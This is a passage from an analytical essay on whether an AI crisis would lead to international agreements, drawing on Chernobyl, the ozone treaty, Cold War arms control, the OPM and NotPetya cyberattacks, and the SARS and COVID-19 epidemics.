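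The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and concluded that the amendment could not pass. The head of the Swiss regulator said too many countries would have been unable to ratify it for domestic reasons (World Nuclear News, *Regulators decide against convention change*). The meeting instead adopted a declaration that its chairman, Rafael Grossi, had prepared with a working group over the previous seven months. Under the text, printed in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), countries should make improvements to existing plants where these are "reasonably practicable or achievable", but the declaration has no legal force.

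Supporters of the preparation view can explain this. The Swiss text arrived almost three years after the accident, when the opportunity had probably passed, and the document that did pass had already been drafted by a working group. States had also already adopted the easier measures after Chernobyl, such as a duty to report accidents.

But Sarkozy's proposal came in time and needed little invention. Fischer records that by the end of 1995 the IAEA had sent 79 expert teams to review safety at nuclear plants, at the invitation of the plants' governments. Making such visits compulsory would have taken away governments' right to refuse them, which several large nuclear powers wanted to keep. It is not clear that earlier drafting would have changed their minds.

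### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The UN Environment Programme brought governments together, and in March 1985 they signed a framework treaty that committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole.

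The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required countries to cut production and consumption of the main CFCs, so unlike the Chernobyl conventions, it forced powerful industries to cut back. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and let the parties tighten the limits as the science improved. Every country has since joined, and the world has phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances from 1990 levels.

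The ozone negotiations also had capable policy entrepreneurs. Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, brokered compromises between governments. In Washington, Secretary of State George Shultz helped persuade an administration that disliked regulation to support a treaty. Both men had a forum and a framework treaty to work with, as the preparation view would predict.

Industry had also changed its position. DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, came to see a profitable market in substitutes and began to support international limits. The substitutes could count as a prepared solution, but they also changed what DuPont wanted, and therefore what the American government could accept. The case therefore fits equally well with the view that states sign agreements that suit their interests.

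### Five conditions for a successful warning shot

Analysts trying to forecast the response to an AI warning shot have compared these disasters with one another and with COVID-19. They concluded that an international agreement is more likely if five conditions already hold:

- a trusted institution exists that has technical expertise and can bring states together;
- the cause of the harm is clear;
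- the harm crosses borders, so that several countries have a direct stake;
- governments' political incentives point the same way;
- a workable response is ready to adopt.

Chernobyl meets all five. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which mattered because the Soviet government might not have attended a conference called by the West, and few Western governments would have trusted one called by Moscow. AI currently looks weak on most of the five. No international body for AI combines the IAEA's technical staff, broad membership and experience of drafting treaties, and the leading powers are competing.

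The list is sensible as a checklist for planning but much less reliable as an explanation, because it rests on a handful of well-documented cases that often come up in debates about AI. People already remember these disasters for leading to a treaty, or for conspicuously failing to. A fairer sample would include obscure accidents, and agreements that no accident preceded.

The small number of cases causes a further problem, which a rough scoring makes visible.

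| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Response ready | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a binding agreement follows exactly when every condition on some list holds. The five conditions can form 31 such lists, ranging from a single condition to all five. Of these, 24 match all four outcomes, and they are the lists that include cross-border harm, political alignment or both. Cross-border harm alone therefore fits the outcomes as well as all five conditions do.

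The seven lists that fail include no conditions other than an institution, a clear cause and a ready response. On this scoring, the conditions that people can prepare in advance do not separate the successes from the failures. But two of the scores are debatable. Eklund had recommendations in 1979 but no treaty text, and nobody had drafted the Swiss amendment in 2011. If both responses count as "not ready", 28 of the 31 lists fit, and a ready response alone would separate the successes from the failures. Because changing these two scores reverses the result, the cases can't settle whether preparation decides what a crisis produces.

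Other entries are uncertain too. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol shortly before scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole, so the treaty may have come before the cause was clear. Political alignment is the hardest condition to score fairly, because the best evidence that governments' incentives matched is usually that they signed an agreement.

### Whether an AI warning shot would lead to action

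Some people who work on AI risk expect a warning shot to get governments to act where arguments have failed. Others, including advocates of an immediate halt to developing more capable AI, warn against waiting for one. They think it quite plausible that no warning shot will ever produce an adequate response.

Their argument starts with the conditions such an event would have to meet. It must happen early enough for governments to act, and it must be shocking, sudden and well beyond what people already expect. The public must also blame AI for it and respond by wanting less AI development. The last condition may be the hardest to meet.

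A commander who sees AI pick out targets several times faster than human staff will probably want more of it. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, which might have seemed a turning point a decade earlier. But drones and ground robots had spread gradually through that war, and a public that sees machines destroyed in place of soldiers has reason to welcome them. A rival government would be more likely to buy such machines than to propose a ban.

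A cyberattack could also speed up AI development. If criminals used AI to shut down a water system, the obvious remedy would be to give defenders better AI. Even an engineered pandemic might do so, because governments would want AI to help design vaccines. Reactor accidents did not create this problem, since nobody proposed building more reactors of the same design to make Europe safer after Chernobyl.

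The argument is persuasive about backlash, but its standard for success is very high, because the advocates ask whether an incident would halt the development of superintelligence. Chernobyl would not meet a comparable standard, since France kept its nuclear programme and Russia and Ukraine kept building reactors, though more slowly. An AI incident might well lead to a duty to report accidents, or to shared procedures for containing a runaway system, without slowing development. Whether that would be enough depends on how dangerous the technology is, which we cannot learn from the history of disasters.

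The advocates also leave out of their scoring whether a legitimate policy is ready when the event happens. They agree that this matters, but exclude it because it isn't a property of the event. Readiness is the factor that people can most easily influence in advance, by drafting agreements, as negotiators did for years with a test ban, or by developing ways to verify limits on AI.

Small incidents may help with preparation. The American industry body set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island became a model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which plant managers founded after Chernobyl. The emergency guidelines that diplomats turned into conventions in 1986 were also largely a response to Three Mile Island. An AI incident that leads to no treaty could likewise produce a draft for use after the next incident, if someone is prepared to write it.

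Rivalry can also stall even modest preparation. In 1985 American officials held back from the IAEA's system for sharing reports of reactor incidents because, according to the GAO report, they wanted assurance that the Soviet Union would contribute useful information and not simply collect theirs. Washington and Beijing could easily reach the same impasse over AI incidents.

Groups other than the supporters of restraint will also have proposals ready. Defence ministries can prepare requests for military AI, and companies can prepare rules that suit them. In Kingdon's framework, any well-placed group with a plan can use a policy window, so the same incident could lead to a treaty in one political climate and to a larger weapons budget in another.

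## The view that interests decide and crises change little

Sceptics think that rivals sign an agreement when its terms already suit both, and that a crisis at most leads them to sign sooner.

The bluntest sceptics are American strategists who distrust arms control altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank, cites Colin Gray's book *House of Cards* and mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Lamberth and Scharre reach a milder conclusion from the historical record. They point out that governments banned chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but also more useful to them. Governments can also negotiate to gain an advantage. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John D. Maurer lists advantage as a purpose alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that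 policymakers often pursue several at once.

This leaves a puzzle. Arms races are expensive, so even bitter rivals should prefer to reach the same balance of power more cheaply.

### Why rivals who would both gain still fail to agree

The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is keeping a deal by letting its rival inspect. They argue that the real obstacle is that inspections would also reveal other information to the rival.

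Their model has two states in a dispute: B, which can try to build a new weapon, and A, which wants to stop it. In each period A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B chooses whether to admit monitors, accepts or rejects any offer, and then decides whether to invest in the weapon. If the investment succeeds, B can demand better terms from then on. Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or resists it through one of these costly actions.

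Under a deal, B refrains and A offers it better terms in return. For this to work, B must expect to lose by cheating. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating for one period. The attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth *G* more to B than being caught and punished. The left side is what B risks losing. *S* is the amount the deal saves the two states together, and the most A can offer B. B loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon, or if A detects an unfinished attempt, which happens with probability τ.

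If A's own spies and satellites make τ high enough, the states can make a "closed" deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in, and they may learn things that would give A an advantage, *g*, in a war or an arms race. The deal then has to meet a second condition. Its savings must at least equal the sum of A's temptation to exploit that advantage and B's temptation to expel the inspectors and arm openly: *g* + (λG − k) ≤ S.

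The figures below are illustrative. They assume that conflict follows if there is no deal, that an attempt costs 1 and that it has a 10% chance of success in each period. The detection column assumes that monitoring reveals nothing else of value.

| Gain from arming (*G*) | Saving from a deal (*S*) | Detection needed (τ) | Largest advantage inspectors may give A (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 33% | 6 |
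| 100 | 10 | 89% | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 39% | 11 |
| 200 | 20 | 94% | 1 |

Doubling the value of the weapon, as in the second row, makes a deal harder in two ways. A has to see much more, and B can safely let A learn much less. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states will not agree, even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

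Sceptics can argue from this that a confrontation may frighten both leaders but leaves them with the same satellites and the same secrets to protect.

### The scanner at the factory gate

Some accounts credit the INF Treaty of 1987 to the war scare of 1983, so the treaty is a good test of the view that crises change little. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles failed between 1980 and 1983, but a second round from 1985 to 1987 produced the treaty.

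Satellites could count missile silos but could not reliably track intermediate-range missiles, which crews could move at night on mobile launchers. In the first round, the United States therefore proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections at missile-related sites. The Soviet side refused because it believed inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons.

American officials then began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology and advanced radar. Coe and Vaynman recount in an online appendix that officials nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

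One Soviet factory posed a problem because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages and left the factory in closed canisters. If inspectors opened every canister, they would learn far more about the SS-25 than Moscow would accept. After the first round broke down, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates. The eventual solution was an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, through the closed canister.

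Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much inspections would harm them. In August 1986 the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, warned the Politburo that inspectors visiting Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", by which he meant weak and disorganised divisions. The politicians outvoted him. They had concluded that the military was mainly hiding its incompetence. The chief Soviet negotiator later offered to let inspectors inside missile factories when the Americans had asked only to post them at the gates. But verification was still holding up the treaty a month before the signing, after the two sides had agreed which missiles to destroy.

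On this account, the agreement depended on a scanner and a new judgement about risk, and the 1983 scare played little part. That supports the model more than it supports the sceptics' broader claim. But new technology did not make the Politburo overrule its generals. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and inspections promised to give him more control over the military and its factories. How much inspections endangered "Soviet security" therefore depended partly on who was judging, which the model does not explain.

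Another pair of negotiations supports the sceptics more strongly. In 1964, with the Cuban missile crisis still recent, the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections this would require, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American plants either. By 1972, ten years after the crisis, better satellites had made inspections unnecessary, and the SALT agreement limited silos and submarine launchers, which satellites could see, instead of the missiles themselves.

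### What the test ban gave each side

Historians can explain the 1963 test ban in much the same way. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States had already suggested the same limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. According to ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomats, Khrushchev accepted a position in July 1963 that the Western powers had long favoured.

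The treaty served both superpowers' interests in Germany. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) summarises the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 arose partly from Soviet fears that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons and challenge the division of the country. A ban on atmospheric tests made a West German bomb much harder to develop. In return, the Soviet Union tacitly agreed to leave West Berlin alone. Trachtenberg describes "a whole web of understandings" behind the treaty.

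Both governments also had China in mind. Kennedy hoped that a treaty would slow China's nuclear programme or at least isolate Beijing. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, cabled from Moscow on 18 July that Khrushchev was mainly preoccupied with his quarrel with the Chinese communists, according to State Department records. Harriman expected Khrushchev to collect as many signatures as possible so that China would stand out for refusing. The two leaders' aims did not fully match, but they could still sign the same treaty. When Harriman sounded him out about joint action against the Chinese programme, Khrushchev was unresponsive and argued that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb.

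Fallout had been a political problem for years. Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The treaty stopped the superpower tests that had caused most of the outrage.

The exception for underground tests also fits Coe and Vaynman's model, because verifying a ban on them would have required inspectors. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even his earlier offer of a few inspections. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the United States was better at underground testing, so the treaty might increase its lead. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine, and the Soviet missile build-up continued.

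### Inspecting a data centre

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

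Engineers are working on ways to check such declarations while revealing less, much as the scanner did for missiles. Daley warns that this may not be enough, because better AI can also extract more secrets from whatever data a country hands over, including data a rival has stored for years. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections.

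Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley draws on, argued in 2023 that two features of a technology determine how severe this problem is. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A missile silo is easy to recognise, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, because inspectors see more secrets when it is widely used. Inspectors have to go inside a uranium enrichment plant because it can make fuel for power stations or for bombs. Governments accept this partly because the plant reveals little about the rest of their forces.

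Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control has a "dead zone" of technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They place five technologies there, including drones and cyber weapons, and find only one treaty covering any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. They failed partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, since an inspector might have to examine the software itself to learn its purpose. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

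Daley is somewhat more hopeful about large training runs, because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power, which makes the data centres easy to find. An inspector can't tell from the chips and power alone whether a model will write advertisements or plan air strikes, so the disagreement matters less for a limit on all large training runs than for a ban on military AI.

### A race that one side might win for good

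Even perfect monitoring would help little if the leading state did not want an agreement. The SALT agreement of 1972 froze two roughly equal missile forces, and each side could still destroy the other afterwards. Daley points out that an AI race may have no such balance if the winner could keep its lead permanently. A state that expected to win would then have little reason even to warn its rival about a training run.

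A state that is behind may not want a freeze either, because a freeze would lock in its inferiority. The Soviet Union raised this objection, among others, in 1964, when it had fewer weapons. Vaynman and Volpe observed that China seemed unwilling to consider nuclear arms control until it had caught up with the United States. Chinese strategists are reportedly just as sceptical of AI deals with a technologically superior rival.

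Coe and Vaynman's model still leaves some room for a deal here. If monitoring were harmless, the weaker state could in principle offer the leader concessions to stop, and both would save the resources they would have spent on the race. But China would have to offer concessions worth about as much to Washington as a lasting monopoly, and Washington would have to trust China to keep making them. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that. The objection is weaker if leads in AI turn out to be temporary. Daley thinks an agreement to give warning of training runs is most plausible when neither side can be sure that its lead will last.

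### How a crisis could change what states want

The main reply to the sceptics is that governments' interests depend partly on their beliefs, including about how dangerous the rivalry is. Suppose a crisis convinces both governments that conflict would be more damaging than they had thought, so that a deal saves 20 instead of 10. In the table, with a gain from arming of 100, the detection needed falls from 89% to 39%, and the advantage that inspectors may give away rises from 1 to 11. A deal that was almost impossible becomes fairly easy, even with the same monitoring technology.

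There is some evidence that this happened in 1963. Worries about Germany, China and fallout all predated the missile crisis, yet Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until late spring 1963. According to Cameron, failure in Cuba had persuaded him that confrontation no longer worked, and Kennedy could face the German nuclear question only after the crisis. Burr and Montford also think that the danger made both sides more interested in a test ban. But the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing was worsening in the same months, and the documents do not show how much the crisis and the quarrel each mattered. Khrushchev may also have learned more about the failure of a particular gamble than about the horror of nuclear war.

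A change of leaders can also alter a government's beliefs. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary (2026). An AI crisis might therefore lead to an agreement indirectly, by bringing in leaders who judge the risks differently.

But a crisis could also make AI look more valuable. If it doubled both the gain from arming, to 200, and the saving from a deal, the detection needed would be 94% and the tolerable advantage would return to 1, no better than before the crisis. As Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out, rivals must be open to a deal before the details of enforcing it matter. A crisis may make them open to a deal without giving them one they can safely verify.

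The timing of an agreement can matter a great deal, so sceptics concede a lot when they say that a crisis affects only timing. Kennedy died less than four months after the test ban was signed, and Khrushchev lost power the following year, so a treaty delayed until 1965 would have depended on two different leaders. Timing could matter even more for AI. If one country could gain a permanent lead, a delay of a few years could allow it to do so before an agreement was reached.

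## The view that AI crises would look more like cyberattacks or epidemics

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy knew what had happened and whom to talk to, and Khrushchev could order the missiles removed. Critics of the nuclear comparison think that in an AI crisis, governments could lack this knowledge, and there could be no single person able to end the crisis. A company or a criminal gang might own the system, copies might be running in dozens of countries, and a government under suspicion might deny any involvement. In that case, governments would respond more as they do to a cyberattack, which a state can disown, or an epidemic, which usually nobody intended, than as they did to the missiles in Cuba.

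### When a historical comparison supports a forecast

An argument by analogy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes it, starts from two things that share some features and concludes that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. Here, the missile crisis and a future AI crisis share a danger of catastrophe, and an agreement followed the missile crisis, so an agreement should follow the AI crisis.

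An argument by analogy is not good just because the two things share many features. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions for arguing from analogy. The shared features must have helped to cause the result in the original case, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that cause. Under these conditions, many familiar contrasts between AI and nuclear weapons are irrelevant. The difference between software and metal matters only if the metal helped to bring about an agreement, for instance by giving satellites something to photograph. Likewise, both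 technologies might kill millions, but this supports a forecast only if fear of mass death moved Kennedy and Khrushchev to reach agreements.

Under Hesse's conditions, the missile crisis could be a good precedent for an AI hotline but a poor one for an AI treaty. The 1963 hotline addressed slow communication between heads of government, and an AI emergency could easily create the same need. The test ban of the same year worked because the United States could detect forbidden explosions from outside Soviet territory. Anyone who cites it as a precedent for limits on AI would need to identify a way to detect violations from abroad.

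Historians disagree about what caused the agreements of 1963, so the test can't be applied without first taking a side. Hesse's causal condition may also be too strict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. For example, in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and correctly predicted from the list alone that pointed metal would attract lightning. But Franklin could propose an experiment to test his prediction, which isn't possible here because a crisis can't be rerun.

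### What researchers do with the nuclear comparison

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works address four problems: how societies first tried to control the bomb, how rivals manage strategic danger, what international institutions and agreements can do, and how governments regulate safety at home.

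According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, that experts disagree about the risks, and that AI changes too fast. Researchers who borrow nuclear ideas face these problems too. One proposal would control advanced chips the way governments control uranium, but its proponents concede that chips emit no detectable radiation and that controlling them may no longer help once someone releases a trained model's parameters.

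Hatz thinks comparing AI to nuclear technology is still useful, because most uses of the comparison don't require the two to be closely alike. People working on AI can borrow concepts such as deterrence and learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that Moscow rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The plan also makes equally radical ideas for AI easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed it.

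This is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, which can supply valuable concepts, warnings and bold ideas. But these don't help predict what governments will do, so they don't support the expectation that an AI crisis would produce an agreement. The review also can't show how widely scholars accept the comparison, because it included only works that drew recommendations from nuclear history.

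Some critics think comparing AI to nuclear weapons is harmful. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that leaders who describe AI as an arms race conclude that they would lose their great-power status if they fell behind, and so compete harder. He would still draw on parts of the nuclear record, especially reducing risks through reciprocal steps.

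The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. He cites the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the IAEA after Hiroshima. Each of these followed a catastrophe, so they give little reason to expect similar changes after a near miss, or after an incident whose victims are companies.

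### The personnel files and the promise about trade secrets

Cyber operations are the closest rival to the nuclear model, and the United States and China have already negotiated over them. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the US government's staff records. According to CCDCOE's *Office of Personnel Management data breach (2015)*, a case file from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, malware had been on OPM's servers since at least 2012. OPM found one intruder, monitored it, and shut down the affected systems in May 2014 to drive it out. A second intruder, posing as a background-check contractor, had already installed a back door and stayed. It copied files over the following months, and nobody noticed until April 2015.

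The thieves took background files on 21.5 million people, mostly applicants for security clearances and their relatives, and about 5.6 million fingerprints. Washington believed that China was responsible but decided not to say so publicly. Chinese officials denied it. According to Lawfare, China reportedly arrested a handful of hackers shortly before its president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington that September. In December, the state news agency Xinhua reported that investigators had concluded that the theft was an ordinary crime. Outsiders had little way of knowing whether the people arrested were responsible.

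During that visit, on 25 September 2015, Xi and Barack Obama announced an understanding on hacking. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, to hold talks twice a year and to set up a hotline. In the transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015), Obama recalled Xi saying he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China, and added that he couldn't vouch for every American either.

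The understanding followed the OPM breach, which had alarmed the public, but it did not cover that kind of theft. Stealing a government's personnel files is traditional espionage, and James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, had said that summer that American agencies would have done the same given the chance.

American pressure explains the agreement between Obama and Xi better than shared alarm does. American prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in May 2014. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on hackers. A week before Xi arrived, he said his administration was preparing measures in response to the hacking and warned of "significant strains" on relations.

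It is harder to say whether China kept its promise. The security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported FireEye's finding that breaches had fallen by 90% in two years, and said China appeared to be abiding by the pledge. But FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. In the nine months after they met, 13 groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In *Cyber Week in Review* (2016), Adam Segal cautioned that the figures did not prove the deal was working.

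The decline began soon after the indictments, which may have contributed to it. It also coincided with Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and a campaign against officials who used state resources for their own ends. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, so it could not be sure whether hackers had stopped or had become stealthier.

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still stealing commercial secrets in breach of the 2015 understanding. That report helped justify tariffs, which gave the Trade Representative a reason to find violations. In July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

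The case still counts against the strongest version of the cyber argument. Companies owned most of the targets and China never admitted to the thefts, yet the two presidents reached an understanding. The denials may have made an agreement easier, because Xi could promise not to do something without admitting that his government had ever done it.

### NotPetya

Two years later a much more destructive attack produced no comparable agreement. On 27 June 2017, hackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, to send malicious code known as NotPetya to the businesses that relied on it. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its real purpose was destruction, and it had no working way to restore the files it scrambled. It spread between machines by itself, partly with a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. Microsoft had released a fix in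 March, but many companies had not installed it.

NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. It spread through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. Even the Russian oil company Rosneft reported an attack. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days and put its losses at up to $300 million. FedEx lost about $400 million and the drug maker Merck considerably more. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

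Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. Britain and the United States did so publicly only on 15 February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, and several allies joined them. The Kremlin called the charge groundless. The United States imposed sanctions the next month and indicted six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020.

No treaty followed the attack. In 2015 a group of UN experts that included Russians and Americans had endorsed voluntary norms, among them one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. A successor group broke up without a consensus report in June 2017, days before the attack. In 2021 UN members, including Russia, reaffirmed the norms. Russia had long called for a treaty on information security, but Western governments suspected that it wanted international backing for censorship and doubted that anyone could verify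 such a treaty.

Companies and insurers made many of the practical adjustments themselves. Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that NotPetya was an act of war, and Merck fought them in court for years. Lloyd's of London later told its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed cyberattacks from standard cyber policies.

Critics of the nuclear comparison expect AI crises to look much like this attack. The harm fell mainly on private firms, crossed borders within hours and came from code that its makers could not recall. The emergency was over by the time governments named a culprit. The argument is weakened by the attack's limited scale. Ten billion dollars is a large loss for companies but a small one for rich countries, and the attack threatened no government's survival. We can't infer from it what governments would do after something ten or a hundred times worse.

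### Epidemics and the duty to report

Diseases offer a more hopeful model, because no country sides with a virus and any country that learns of an outbreak early can protect its own people. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that the Cold War hotline fits only part of the AI problem. Nuclear arsenals, Yang notes, belong to a few states, sit in known places and are controlled through chains of command, while most AI risk lacks these features.

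The main treaty on outbreaks is the International Health Regulations. By the 1990s it required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in 1995 to revise it but made slow progress for years. In November 2002 a new respiratory disease, SARS, appeared in southern China. The Chinese government did not report it to the WHO until February 2003, and officials hid cases in Beijing until April. The disease infected about 8,000 people in more than two dozen countries and killed 774 of them.

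In May 2005, governments adopted new regulations that require a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event might become an international emergency, whatever the disease. The WHO may also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries, and ask the government concerned to confirm them. As with the Chernobyl conventions, much of the drafting had begun before the disaster, and states accepted a duty to report but no penalty for failing to do so.

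Unofficial reports matter because they make a hidden outbreak more likely to be discovered, which can give a government more reason to report it. Suppose that reporting an outbreak costs a country *c* in lost trade and travel and brings it *b* in foreign help. If it stays silent, others find out with probability *p*, and it then loses *d*. A government that cares only about its own costs will report when *c* − *b* is less than *pd*. If, for illustration, *c* is 10, *b* is 2 and *d* is 16, it reports only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. That threshold falls to 25% if other countries respond more mildly and *c* is 6, and rises to 75% if they respond more harshly and *c* is 14.

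Governments have often responded to reports of outbreaks in ways that hurt the country reporting them. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported a new COVID-19 variant, Omicron, and within days Britain, the United States and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for its skill in detecting variants. A country that reported a dangerous AI incident might likewise face bans on its products. Rivals could also learn from the report what the country's AI systems can do, which is rarely a concern when reporting a virus.

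The new regulations did not prevent a repeat of 2003. The WHO's staff learned of a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019 and had to ask China about it. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January. The pandemic also soon became a political dispute between countries. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the virus, China imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley, officially because of dumping.

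COVID-19 killed millions of people across the world, but this shared danger led only slowly to a limited agreement. WHO members did not decide to negotiate a pandemic agreement until December 2021, and they adopted one in May 2025. The United States, which was leaving the organisation, took no part in the final stage of the talks. The text denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates. It envisages manufacturers setting aside a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests for the WHO to distribute, but governments left the detailed rules for an annex, and the agreement could not open for signature until they had settled that annex.

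Governments had moved much faster on measures that demanded less of them. Amendments to the health regulations, which included a definition of a "pandemic emergency", passed in June 2024 and took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. Sharing information is easier than sharing scarce vaccines, even after a common disaster. Rivals also find it easier to cooperate when neither is to blame. At the news conference where Obama announced the understanding with China on hacking, he praised China's help against Ebola in West Africa, an outbreak that had begun in neither country.

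### Comparing one feature at a time

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that cyberattacks and epidemics don't fit AI as a whole either. Viruses don't write software or give their owners a military advantage, and most cyberattacks end when someone repairs the computers. Each comparison is more useful as evidence about particular features of AI than as a model for all of it.

| Case | Who could stop the harm | Was the source disputed? | What governments agreed |
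|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Two leaders | At first | Hotline and test ban |
| Commercial hacking, to 2015 | Chinese authorities, in part | Yes | A political promise, talks and a hotline |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Nobody, once it had spread | Yes | No new treaty |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Health services in many countries | Not for long | Binding duty to report outbreaks |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Nobody, once it had spread | Yes, and still | Amended regulations and a limited agreement |

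Some of the supposed differences shrink in this comparison. Denial was part of the missile crisis too. On 25 October, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations refused to admit that there were missiles in Cuba, and the American ambassador then displayed the photographs. The 1962 crisis differed in that everyone could look at the evidence while the crisis was still going on. Private ownership of the targets did not prevent an agreement in 2015, when China wanted to protect a summit and avoid sanctions.

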